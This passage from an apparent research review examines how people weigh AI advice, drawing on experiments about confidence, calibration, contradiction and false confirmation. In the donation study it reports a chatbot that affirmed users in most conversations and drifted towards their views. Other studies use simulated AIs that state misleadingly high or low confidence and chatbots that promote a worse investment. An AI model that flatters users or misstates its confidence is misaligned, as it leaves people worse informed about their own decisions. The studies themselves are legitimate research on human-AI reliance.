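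In the second experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate and well calibrated their own judgments and the adviser's were. Participants still made the same errors, and across the study the shortfall was especially large with the best advisers. So publishing an AI's accuracy may not be enough to make people use its advice well. However, the advisers gave no reasons, and a good explanation might help people see why the advice applies to their case.

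People discount advice from other people as well as from machines. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards good ones. If two independent estimates are equally accurate, the best simple policy is to average them, which means moving 50% of the way. People therefore gave even apparently good advisers slightly less weight than averaging would give an equally accurate adviser.

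*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends this caution, arguing that people in experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but they bring habits from a world where too much trust can do serious harm. This is a plausible explanation of the habit, but it doesn't make the habit accurate in the dots experiment, where the advisers had no interests of their own and participants could see their records. Still, the same habit protects people from bad advisers, which is a reason not to train them to accept more advice of every kind.

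### When the AI accuses someone of lying

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, studied lie detection. Earlier research that they cite found laypeople no better than chance at telling lies from truths. In this study, 373 people read statements about operations, car accidents and missed deadlines. Each statement came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants gave their own rating on the same scale. The researchers had made up the verdicts. They told some participants that the detector was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate.

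Participants using the better detector would have told truths from lies better by copying its verdict every time. Given one true and one false statement picked at random, the detector had a 90% chance of rating the true one higher, and participants had a 76% chance. With the weaker detector, the figures were 54% for the detector and 57% for participants. That difference could be due to chance, so participants were not measurably worse off for departing from its verdicts.

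People departed much further from verdicts of "lie" than from verdicts of "true", and furthest when the detector was most confident of a lie. The averages suggest that people mostly softened these accusations, although Loconte and colleagues describe this as rejection. The most confident accusations averaged about −45, while participants' ratings of the same statements averaged about −19 with the better detector and −5 with the weaker one, both still on the "lie" side. When the better detector's accusations were stronger, participants' ratings also moved further towards "lie", but by a smaller amount. The ratings varied widely, so some participants reversed the verdict.

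Belief in one's own ability explains part of this. Participants who thought they could outperform the detector departed further from it, but the correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone falsely. That reluctance can justify demanding strong evidence before acting on an accusation, but it is a weaker reason for rating a statement as less likely to be a lie, especially here, where the ratings had no consequences for the people who wrote the statements.

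### Quiz teams that missed help

People who know their subject and are competing to win reject good advice far less often. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) followed 23 experienced quiz players through 24 matches. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers.

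When a team was wrong and at least one AI had the right answer, the team failed to use it in 3.9% of cases. When a team was right at first, it switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of cases. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was the larger problem, but the two rates come from very different situations.

In most cases where help was available, the team was unsure of its own answer. Unsure teams missed the help only 1.1% of the time, compared with 16.9% for teams that were confident of a wrong answer. When the team was right at first, at least one of the two AIs agreed with it in about nine out of ten cases. When neither agreed, the team gave up its right answer 12.9% of the time.

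It is fairer to compare only confident teams whose answer neither AI shared. These teams kept a wrong answer in 8.3% of 157 cases and gave up a right one in 8.9% of 56 cases. The second figure is only about five answers, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance in these cases.

About half of the missed help in the study came from cases where one AI shared the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. There were 31 such cases, and the team missed the help in 20 of them. Since one AI agreed with these teams, it would be misleading to attribute their mistakes to a general distrust of AI.

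### How both errors can occur together

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants both rejected correct advice and accepted wrong advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. About two-thirds of their rejections were mistakes, which suggests they trusted the AI too little. But they also accepted 61% of its wrong answers, which suggests they trusted it too much.

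Both descriptions are accurate, because participants could barely tell good advice from bad. They accepted 72% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones. Encouraging such people to follow the AI more would make them reject less correct advice but accept more wrong advice. With one version of the interface, participants accepted 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. With another, they accepted 77.4% and overrode 35.4%.

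How often the AI is wrong also affects which error a researcher notices. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the model almost always gave a wrong answer, so people had hardly any chance to reject a right one. The fact-checkers had a calibrated AI, and their main error was following it too little when its confidence was high. These results are compatible, since the same person could produce both.

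That person may have the same attitude to AI in every case. If Omar, the imaginary judge, kept the answers he was 90% sure of and switched on the rest, he would on average give up 6 right answers that he doubted and keep 8 wrong ones that he felt sure of. If he were more confident in all his answers, he would give up fewer right ones and keep more wrong ones. He could reduce both errors only if his confidence better separated his right answers from his wrong ones, or if he had some way to recognise when the AI is mistaken.

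Even people who watch an AI closely can reject it too late or too early. In another part of the quiz, the AI teammates could answer on their own, and teams could silence one that they considered unreliable. Gor and colleagues compared when teams did this with the moment that would have earned the most points. Teams acted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. No team could have known the best moment in advance, so some errors were unavoidable. Still, eight of the nine teams scored more points on average than they would have if they had never silenced an AI teammate.

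## What makes people lean towards the AI or away from it?

When people disagree with an AI, they seem to weigh their confidence in their own answer against their confidence in the AI's. For example, quiz teams that were unsure almost always took correct help from an AI, while teams that were confident of a wrong answer failed to take it about one time in six. Anything that changes either level of confidence can change which answer people choose, even if it has no bearing on which answer is right.

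### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reviews earlier evidence that people ask for less advice when they feel sure of themselves and more when they think well of the adviser. Some of the work it cites suggests that self-confidence matters more than confidence in the AI.

In the first of two experiments, 200 people wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before writing each plan, they rated their confidence in themselves and in AI, and could then press a button to see a plan by GPT-4. Those who asked for it tended to have more confidence in AI and less in themselves. Afterwards, people who had seen the plan were more confident in AI than before, and people who had declined it were more confident in themselves.

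These people chose whether to take advice, so the advice may not have caused the change. In the second experiment, the researchers decided at random which of 300 people would receive it. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in both AI and themselves.

That extra confidence did not come from careful checking. In the first experiment, the researchers had removed a key step from each of the AI's plans. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. So advice can raise both sides of the comparison at once, and make people more confident in the result without making them better at finding its errors.

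### How confident people assume an AI to be

Human advisers usually show how sure they are, for example by hesitating. Many AI systems give no such sign, so people have to guess how confident the system is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on these guesses. In the first, 113 people watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident the agent seemed. The agent was supposedly another person in half the trials and a robot in the other half. The researchers generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way, so the two performed equally well.

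Participants put the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. The gap was about as large when the researchers dropped the pictures of the agents and called the machine a "computer algorithm" (57 and 48). It was smaller for questions about which of two countries has the larger population (63 and 59). There was no overall difference when the agents had to name the emotion on a face.

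Participants also rated an agent as more confident when it answered quickly and when it was right. Speed is a reasonable sign of a person's confidence, but it can mislead people about a computer, which may answer a hard question as fast as an easy one.

Colombatto and Fleming attribute the gap in rated confidence between the robot and the person to beliefs about accuracy, which they tested in their last experiment. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both then performed at 65%, but participants rated the first as more confident, at 59 compared with 55. So expected accuracy can affect the ratings. However, a 25-point difference in accuracy produced a gap of only four points, about half the gap between the robot and the person. Either people start with much stronger beliefs about machines than this short demonstration could create, or something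 besides expected accuracy also contributes.

Another of the experiments tested whether people act on such beliefs. Fifty-two participants did the image task themselves, then saw a person's or an algorithm's choice and could reverse their own. The adviser disagreed in 36% of trials, and participants reversed their choice in about 30% of those. They did so more often when they had been wrong, which shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. The odds of a reversal were also about four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm as when it came from a person, even though the two advisers were equally accurate.

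This experiment did not measure how confident the advisers seemed, so it can't show that people followed the algorithm because they thought it was confident. They may have thought it was more likely to be right. That belief would explain both the higher ratings in the other experiments and the extra reversals in this one.

The result seems to conflict with Pearson and colleagues' study of real and synthetic faces, in which it made no detectable difference whether a prediction was said to come from an AI or from humans. One possible reason is that each participant in that study dealt with only one kind of adviser, whereas Colombatto and Fleming's participants dealt with both in turn. In their first experiment, the robot's advantage was larger among people who had watched the person first, which suggests that a label may matter more when people have just seen the alternative.

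### When the AI states its confidence

An AI that shows how confident it is could save people from guessing when to rely on it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of accurate and misleading confidence labels. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

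The confidence label was appropriate on eight puzzles, where the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It was misleading on seven, where the AI was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The AI gave the other five answers with medium confidence.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with suitable labels and by 2 on those with misleading ones. These are differences between two accuracy rates, although the paper's abstract writes them as "+20%" and "+2%". People started from a low level, so 20 points is a large improvement. But everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may account for part of the gap.

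To find out which errors the labels caused, Fregosi and colleagues compared how often people handled advice badly with how often they handled it well. In their index, a score above 1 means that the bad response was more common:

| Situation | AI expresses high confidence | AI expresses low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person first wrong, AI right: keeping the wrong answer compared with correcting it | 0.53 | 5.96 |
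| Person first right, AI wrong: giving up the right answer compared with keeping it | 0.46 | 0.14 |

In this experiment, people usually did not follow correct advice when the AI expressed low confidence in it. They were more likely to give up a right answer when the AI's wrong advice was confident than when it was hesitant, but even then they kept the right answer more often than not. Under-reliance on correct but hesitant advice was therefore the more striking failure.

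Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated the AI as slightly more useful when the labels suited the answers. But the figures in the table can be explained without this. Misleading labels were always "low" for right answers and "high" for wrong ones, so people who took every label at face value would have made the same errors. The usefulness ratings also depended far more on how confident the AI was (2.48 out of 4 for high and 1.87 for low) than on whether the label was suitable (2.21 when it was and 2.09 when it wasn't).

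An AI that overstates its confidence might improve people's decisions if they would otherwise give its advice too little weight. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which this sometimes happened. An AI that exaggerates all its confidence scores is badly calibrated, but its right answers can still have higher scores than its errors. The misleading labels in the puzzle experiment reversed that order, so they damaged the AI's metacognitive sensitivity as well as its calibration, which helps to explain why they were so harmful.

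### Why a less accurate AI can help more

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculated how much an AI's metacognitive sensitivity is worth to the person it advises. In their model, the person works out from the AI's stated confidence how likely its answer is to be right. They accept the answer if that probability is at least as high as the probability that their own answer is right, and otherwise keep their own. This gives a threshold for the AI's confidence, and the expected result is:

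Final accuracy = share of cases in which the AI is right and above the threshold + (person's accuracy × share of cases in which the AI is below the threshold)

Suppose someone answers 100 multiple-choice questions, gets 60% right, and is equally sure of every answer. One AI gets 80 right, but its confidence is no higher when it is right than when it is wrong, so the person's best strategy is to follow it every time and get 80 right. A second AI gets only 70 right, but it is confident in exactly those 70. The person accepts those answers and relies on their own judgment for the other 30, getting 18 of them right. The total is 88, so the person does better with the less accurate AI.

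For two AIs like these, the less accurate one helps more if:

Its accuracy + (1 − its accuracy) × person's accuracy > accuracy of the other AI

With the numbers above, the second AI is the better choice only if the person is right in more than a third of the 30 cases the AI gets wrong. The model assumes that people are as accurate in those cases as in any others. If the AI fails mainly on cases that people also find hard, its advantage can disappear. Someone who got only 8 of the 30 right would finish with 78 right, and would have done better with the first AI.

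The person must therefore have something to contribute. Li and Steyvers found that a less accurate AI never leads to better results than a more accurate one when the person performs at chance, because such a person should always defer, and only the AI's accuracy then counts. But they modelled chance as 1% accuracy. On a question with four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so guessing could still correct some of the AI's errors when it signals doubt. If the two AIs were close enough in accuracy, the less accurate one could then lead to better results even for someone who is guessing.

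The researchers tested the idea with 110 people in five groups, each with a different AI. Participants watched dots in four colours move for three seconds, chose the most common colour and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer with its confidence and could revise their own. The correct answer appeared after each of the 100 trials.

| AI's accuracy | AI's metacognitive sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
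|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The last AI was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, yet their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. They also ended up more accurate than the groups whose AI was right 66% of the time but had a sensitivity of 0.89 or less. If the AI's confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, accepting every confident answer and using their own judgment for the rest would have given about 55 + 0.57 × 45 = 81% right, so participants came close to getting the full benefit.

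Participants had the advantage of seeing the correct answer after every trial, which let them learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. Many real tasks offer no such feedback. The model also assumes that people know how accurate they are, but the fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues greatly overrated their own evidence. People who do this will set the threshold too high.

Developers may also rarely have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of older open language models, such as Llama 2, on a reading test. The more accurate models usually had more informative confidence, with a correlation of 0.84. The exceptions matter most when two models have similar accuracy, because their accuracy scores then don't show which is the better adviser.

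### What people say and what they do

A good reason to distrust an adviser does not always weaken its influence. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds. One fund strictly dominated the other, so nobody had a good financial reason to choose the worse one. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers paid under an incentive scheme also swayed people, but less.

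However, a meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a strong preference for human advice, or "human superiority effect", in decisions. It separates deciding whether to follow advice from only evaluating it. The fund experiment therefore does not show that AI advice is generally more persuasive than human advice.

Participants' attitudes did not match their behaviour in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). They decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no adviser. The study involved 572 people, including the human advisers.

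People rated the AI advisers as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, with differences of more than 0.9 standard deviations on all three, which is large for a psychology experiment. But there were no statistically significant differences in how much people chose to donate, which averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no adviser.

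The advice may still have had an effect. The AI group gave £4.60 less on average than the group without an adviser, with a margin of error of nearly £6 either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1. The average could also hide individual changes, if some people raised their donations after the conversation and others lowered them.

The advisers' messages help to explain why better ratings did not lead to different donations. When advisers suggested a sum, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90, so even a participant who trusted the AI completely would have had little reason to donate a different amount. The AI also affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and both almost never challenged the person outright. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly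 to make the donation decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it moved towards the user's view, which left few disagreements in which trust could have affected the donation.

### What trust questionnaires can measure

Questionnaires have some predictive value. In Colombatto and Fleming's advice experiment, ratings of an adviser's trustworthiness correlated at 0.50 with how often people took its advice, which accounts for a quarter of the variation. But participants gave these ratings at the end, so some of them may have trusted the adviser more because they had followed it. This is plausible because receiving advice was enough to raise people's confidence in AI in the event-planning experiments.

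A high trust rating can also reflect how pleasant the adviser was. In the donation study, people who felt that an adviser agreed with and reassured them tended to find the adviser less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers. A company that adjusted its chatbot to get better trust ratings could therefore end up with one that agrees more often and warns users less often when they are wrong.

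The questions are also usually too general. "Do you trust AI?" and "Would you rather have a human adviser?" are about advisers in general, whereas a decision depends on one answer to one problem. Someone can prefer human advice in general and still reasonably accept an AI's recommendation about a fund they know nothing about. To learn why a person leaned one way, a researcher would need to ask them, for each case, how likely their own answer is to be right and how likely the AI's is. Comparing both estimates with the truth would show which was mistaken. A person who overrates the AI needs different help from one who underrates their own judgment, even if both follow the same wrong answer.

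## What happens when the AI contradicts a person's first judgment?

When an AI's answer differs from the one a person has just given, the person can look at the evidence again, switch to the AI's answer without doing so, dismiss the advice, or keep their answer but feel less sure of it. Only a person who re-examines the evidence is using the disagreement to find out who is right. Re-examination can lead to either answer, so researchers can't tell from final answers alone how often it happens.

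### How to tell the responses apart

Researchers can look for the following signs:

| Response | Time and checking | Final answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-examining the evidence | Takes longer, returns to the case or looks something up | Switches more often when first wrong | Rises or falls, depending on what the person finds |
| Switching without re-examination | Little extra time, no checking | Switches about as often when first right as when first wrong | Often as high as before |
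| Dismissing the advice | Little extra time, no checking | Keeps the first answer | Unchanged |
| Keeping the answer with less confidence | Varies | Keeps the first answer | Falls |

All of these signs of rethinking can mislead. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who took longer after seeing AI advice changed their stated beliefs more. But the paper warns against treating this as cause and effect, because part of the time went into deciding whether and how far to move a slider.

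Checking the evidence is a better sign that people are thinking again than taking longer to decide, but people choose when to check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants agreed with the AI in 50% of the trials in which they reported using evidence and in 64% of the others. The evidence may have shown them that the advice was bad, or they may have looked at it because they already doubted the AI.

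People can switch to the AI's answer more often when their own is wrong than when it is right, even if they haven't reconsidered the question. They tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so they can produce this pattern just by giving way whenever they are, say, only 60% sure. To show that people re-examined their answers, a researcher would have to show that the pattern is stronger than their first confidence ratings predict.

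### Contradicting people's diagnoses

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured answers, confidence and time together. Their 81 participants each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms (648 trials in total), chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave a brief reason, and participants answered again. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that the supposed AI confirmed four of each person's choices and contradicted the other four, whatever the person had chosen.

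| | After agreement | After contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to the final diagnosis | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Timing began after the voice had finished, so the extra time was not spent listening. A few very long pauses, one of nearly three minutes, inflated the averages. The estimates from a statistical model that allowed for these pauses were 2.6 and 4.7 seconds. Half the recommendations came in a human-like voice and half in a machine-like one. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but the type of voice made no detectable difference to their diagnoses, confidence or speed.

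Average confidence changed little after contradiction because two opposite changes partly cancelled out. In the 176 trials in which people kept their diagnosis, their confidence fell by an average of 0.36 points. In the 148 in which they switched, they were on average 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Some of the people who kept their diagnosis may have dismissed the advice, and others may have lost much more than 0.36 points of confidence.

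Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see confirmation bias in these results, meaning that people gave more weight to information that supported what they already believed. They argue that someone equally sensitive to both kinds of advice would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gained after agreement, but this isn't true of people who can switch to the AI's answer. Suppose someone is 60% sure of one of two answers, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI agrees, the odds rule from earlier gives their shared answer an 86% chance of being right. If it disagrees, its answer is 73% likely to be right, so the person should switch and be more confident than before. Average confidence can therefore hold steady after contradiction without any bias.

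The small loss of confidence among people who kept their answers is better evidence for bias. Someone who was 90% sure, and knew that the AI was right 80% of the time, should keep their answer but become only 69% sure of it. However, some participants may have thought the AI was a poor adviser, which would make a small loss reasonable. The researchers did not measure how accurate each participant believed the AI to be.

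It's also impossible to know whether the extra time helped, because the researchers, who were not clinicians, wrote the cases from an artificial dataset and did not score the diagnoses for correctness. Being contradicted slowed people down and often changed their minds, but their new diagnoses may have been better or worse than the old ones. Eight cases are too few to reveal any lasting loss of confidence.

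### Does the extra time improve the answer?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people looked at the records of 15 university students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. They answered, saw the AI's prediction, and answered again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

People's second decisions took 54% as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, almost the same ratio as in the self-diagnosis experiment. They changed their answer in 42.9% of disagreements: 48% of those in which the AI was right and 34% of those in which it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have achieved by copying the AI every time.

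The gap between 48% and 34% shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats this as a signal detection problem, which separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general readiness to accept advice. The standard measure of the ability is:

d′ = z(switching rate when the AI is right) − z(switching rate when the AI is wrong)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A score of 0 means the person switches equally often in both cases. Ruth scores 0, and the more discerning version of Omar scores about 1.5. Participants in the student study scored about 0.4, much closer to Ruth than to Omar.

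People who took longer over their second decision were no more accurate. They got 75.1% right when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% right when they took more than twenty. They probably spent longer on harder cases, so this doesn't mean that thinking made them worse. *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* reports a similar pattern among medical residents. They took longer when a case came with a wrong diagnostic suggestion, but their times didn't differ detectably between the cases they diagnosed correctly and those they got wrong.

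The time may also go into reading the AI's argument. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants who saw a written explanation of each prediction took about four times as long over their second decision as those who saw none. Among those who saw explanations and had no previous experience of AI, the extra time hardly helped them work out who was right, as they switched to the AI's prediction in 76.7% of disagreements when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

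### Where people look

Eye tracking can show whether people return to the case itself. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the gaze of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed images of moles and melanomas with help from an AI. When the AI gave no explanation, their eyes came to rest an average of 19.6 times per case when their diagnosis differed from the AI's and 14.2 times when it matched. So dermatologists who rejected the AI's diagnosis did not usually dismiss it at a glance.

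However, the researchers did not record a diagnosis before the advice appeared, so a dermatologist who switched to the AI's view counted as agreeing with it. The longer look may also have led to the disagreement instead of resulting from it. Dermatologists also looked slightly longer at difficult images.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tracked the eye movements and on-screen actions of 56 medical students and doctors as they judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the 24 X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that identified which part of the X-ray to inspect. The researchers recorded a check whenever someone enlarged or closely inspected the image, or opened the card.

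| Response to wrong advice | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Accepted after a check | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Rejected after a check | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected with no recorded check | 33.9% | 31.5% |

Without the card, people accepted about four in ten of the wrong recommendations that they checked and just over half of those that they did not. When the advice was wrong, participants without the card looked at the X-ray for an average of 4.3 seconds and moved their eyes between it and the AI's output six times. People with no recorded check therefore did not necessarily ignore the X-ray, and may have seen enough to notice some of the errors. As in the dermatology study, nobody gave a first judgment, so it is unknown how many changed their minds.

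Some doctors describe the AI as a prompt to think again. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), seven of the 158 people who left comments wrote that the advice made them think harder or re-evaluate the patient. One spent longer on the case because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". The comments were voluntary, so we can't tell from them how common this was.

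### Weak evidence or more caution?

A slow decision can mean that the evidence is unclear or that the person wants more of it before answering. Evidence-accumulation models try to separate these causes by analysing choices and response times together. The models assume that evidence for each possible response builds up until one response has enough. The accumulation rate is how fast the evidence builds, and the threshold is how much the person requires. In simplified form:

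Decision time = distance to the threshold ÷ accumulation rate + time to see the case and press a key

Clear evidence accumulates faster, which speeds up the decision. Caution raises the threshold for deciding, which slows the decision but makes errors less likely. People who are inclined to agree before looking at the evidence may also start closer to the threshold for agreeing.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, applied such a model to two experiments with 46 online participants each. An X-ray appeared together with a recommendation, "fractured" or "not fractured", and participants pressed a key to agree or disagree. In one half of the session the advice supposedly came from an AI. In the other half it supposedly came from people, who were other participants in the first experiment and radiologists in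 the second. Participants gave no judgment before the advice, so the conflict was between the advice and the X-ray.

In the first experiment, the model estimated these accumulation rates:

| | Rate for "agree" | Rate for "disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matches the X-ray | 4.01 | 2.06 |
| Advice conflicts with the X-ray | 1.54 | 4.05 |

When the advice was wrong, evidence for disagreeing built up faster than evidence for agreeing, and about as fast as evidence for agreeing did when the advice was right. People still took about an eighth of a second longer when the advice was wrong. In the model, this delay comes from the threshold, which is the amount of evidence people need before they respond. For human advice, the distance to the threshold was 3.51 for agreeing with a correct recommendation and 4.43 for disagreeing with a wrong one. In the second experiment, the two distances were almost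 equal, at 4.18 and 4.23, and wrong advice no longer slowed people down. It is therefore uncertain whether people generally need more evidence before they contradict an adviser.

The accumulation rates for AI and human advice were similar in both experiments, probably because they depended mainly on how well the advice fitted the X-ray, which the adviser's name does not change. People responded slightly more slowly to the AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. Van Maanen and colleagues attribute the delay to a slightly higher threshold. In the first experiment, the distance to the threshold for agreeing with correct advice was 3.90 for the AI and 3.51 for humans, and at a rate of 4.01 the difference adds about a tenth of a second. The evidence for a higher threshold was weaker in the second experiment.

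Algorithm aversion, or extra caution toward an AI's advice, had little effect on what people decided. In the first experiment, people agreed with the AI about as often as with the other participants. In the second, the clearest difference was that they accepted 88% of the AI's correct "not fractured" recommendations, compared with 92% of the radiologists'.

The model also provides another possible explanation for why people in the self-diagnosis and student studies took longer after the AI contradicted them. They may have become more cautious, or they may have needed more time because the AI's answer conflicted with their own evidence. Separating these explanations would take far more decisions per person than either study collected.

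### When the AI shares the mistake

Contradiction at least gives people a reason to look again. When the AI repeats a person's mistake, the person sees no sign of a problem and rarely reconsiders. In the student study, people changed fewer than 1% of the answers that the AI had confirmed. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the AI's explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong answer to prove they were reading. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, and all of them had already chosen the same answer as the AI.

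People and AI can often make the same errors. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people's first answers matched the AI's in about 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

Agreement also makes people more confident. Clinicians interviewed for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* said they felt more confident when the AI's information matched their plan, although many others who agreed with it said it hadn't influenced them. Such confidence is often reasonable, but when the person and the AI make the same mistake, it strengthens a false belief. In the self-diagnosis experiment, the researchers randomly assigned whether the AI agreed, so the results show that agreement can raise confidence. Because the experiment had no correct answers, it can't show how often that confidence was misplaced.

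*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied false confirmation in experts. Twenty-eight people who worked in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they estimated the percentages again with predictions from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half the images. For half the images in each round, a timer gave them ten seconds.

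The researchers counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than five percentage points off. Among cases in which the first and final estimates were both wrong, they calculated how much the first estimate and the AI's prediction each contributed to the final one:

| AI's prediction | Weight of the first estimate | Weight of the AI's prediction | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the first estimate, and wrong in the same direction | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
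| More than 15 points away | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the pathologists gave more weight to the AI when it supported their mistake. But the way they selected cases could produce some of this difference. The analysis dropped a case if the pathologist adopted a distant prediction that was correct, because the final estimate was then right, but kept it if the pathologist adopted a nearby prediction that was wrong. The AI's weight would therefore look lower for distant predictions even if pathologists treated all predictions alike. The difference in confidence is also hard to interpret, because images on which the pathologist and the AI gave similar estimates may have been easier to judge.

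Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of the study's errors.

The pathology team expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse but found the opposite. They measured how closely the gap between the final estimate and the AI's prediction followed the gap between the first estimate and that prediction. The slope was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it, which they interpret as weaker confirmation bias under time pressure. They did not test whether the two slopes differed by more than chance.

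The lower slope could also simply mean that people in a hurry followed the AI more, whether or not it supported their first estimate. Someone who always moves 35% of the way towards the AI keeps 65% of the original gap, and someone who always moves 44% of the way keeps 56%. The average reliance score was indeed higher under time pressure, at 0.55 compared with 0.49, on a scale where 1 means adopting the AI's prediction completely. So the experiment gives little reason to think that hurrying protects experts from false confirmation.

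## Does disagreement wear down people's confidence in their own judgment?

Someone who keeps an answer after an AI contradicts it may still come away less sure of it, and often they should. Suppose a person is 80% sure of one of two answers, and an AI that is also right 80% of the time gives the other. If their errors are independent, the odds rule gives:

Odds that the person is right = (4 ÷ 1) × (1 ÷ 4) = 1 to 1

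The person's confidence should therefore fall from 80% to 50%. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, it should fall to 73%. Both figures assume that people who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time. If those people were right only 65% of the time, their answer would have a 32% chance of being right when the more accurate AI disagreed, and they should switch.

Losses like these are warranted doubt. A loss of confidence is erosion if it is larger than the evidence warrants, is unrelated to whether the person was wrong, or carries over into later judgments the person makes alone.

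A person who was right should still lose some confidence when a good AI disagrees, because they can't yet know which of them is right. Over many cases, though, people should lose less confidence in their correct answers than in their errors, because they usually have better evidence for the correct ones. A lasting loss of confidence can help an overconfident person, but it does harm when it leaves people less confident than their accuracy justifies.

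### Does confidence fall too far?

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports an experiment that can be compared with the odds rule. The researchers showed 377 people photographs of 160 faces. Participants estimated the probability that each person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their estimate. The AI judged 76% of the faces correctly, and participants' first answers were correct about 62% of the time.

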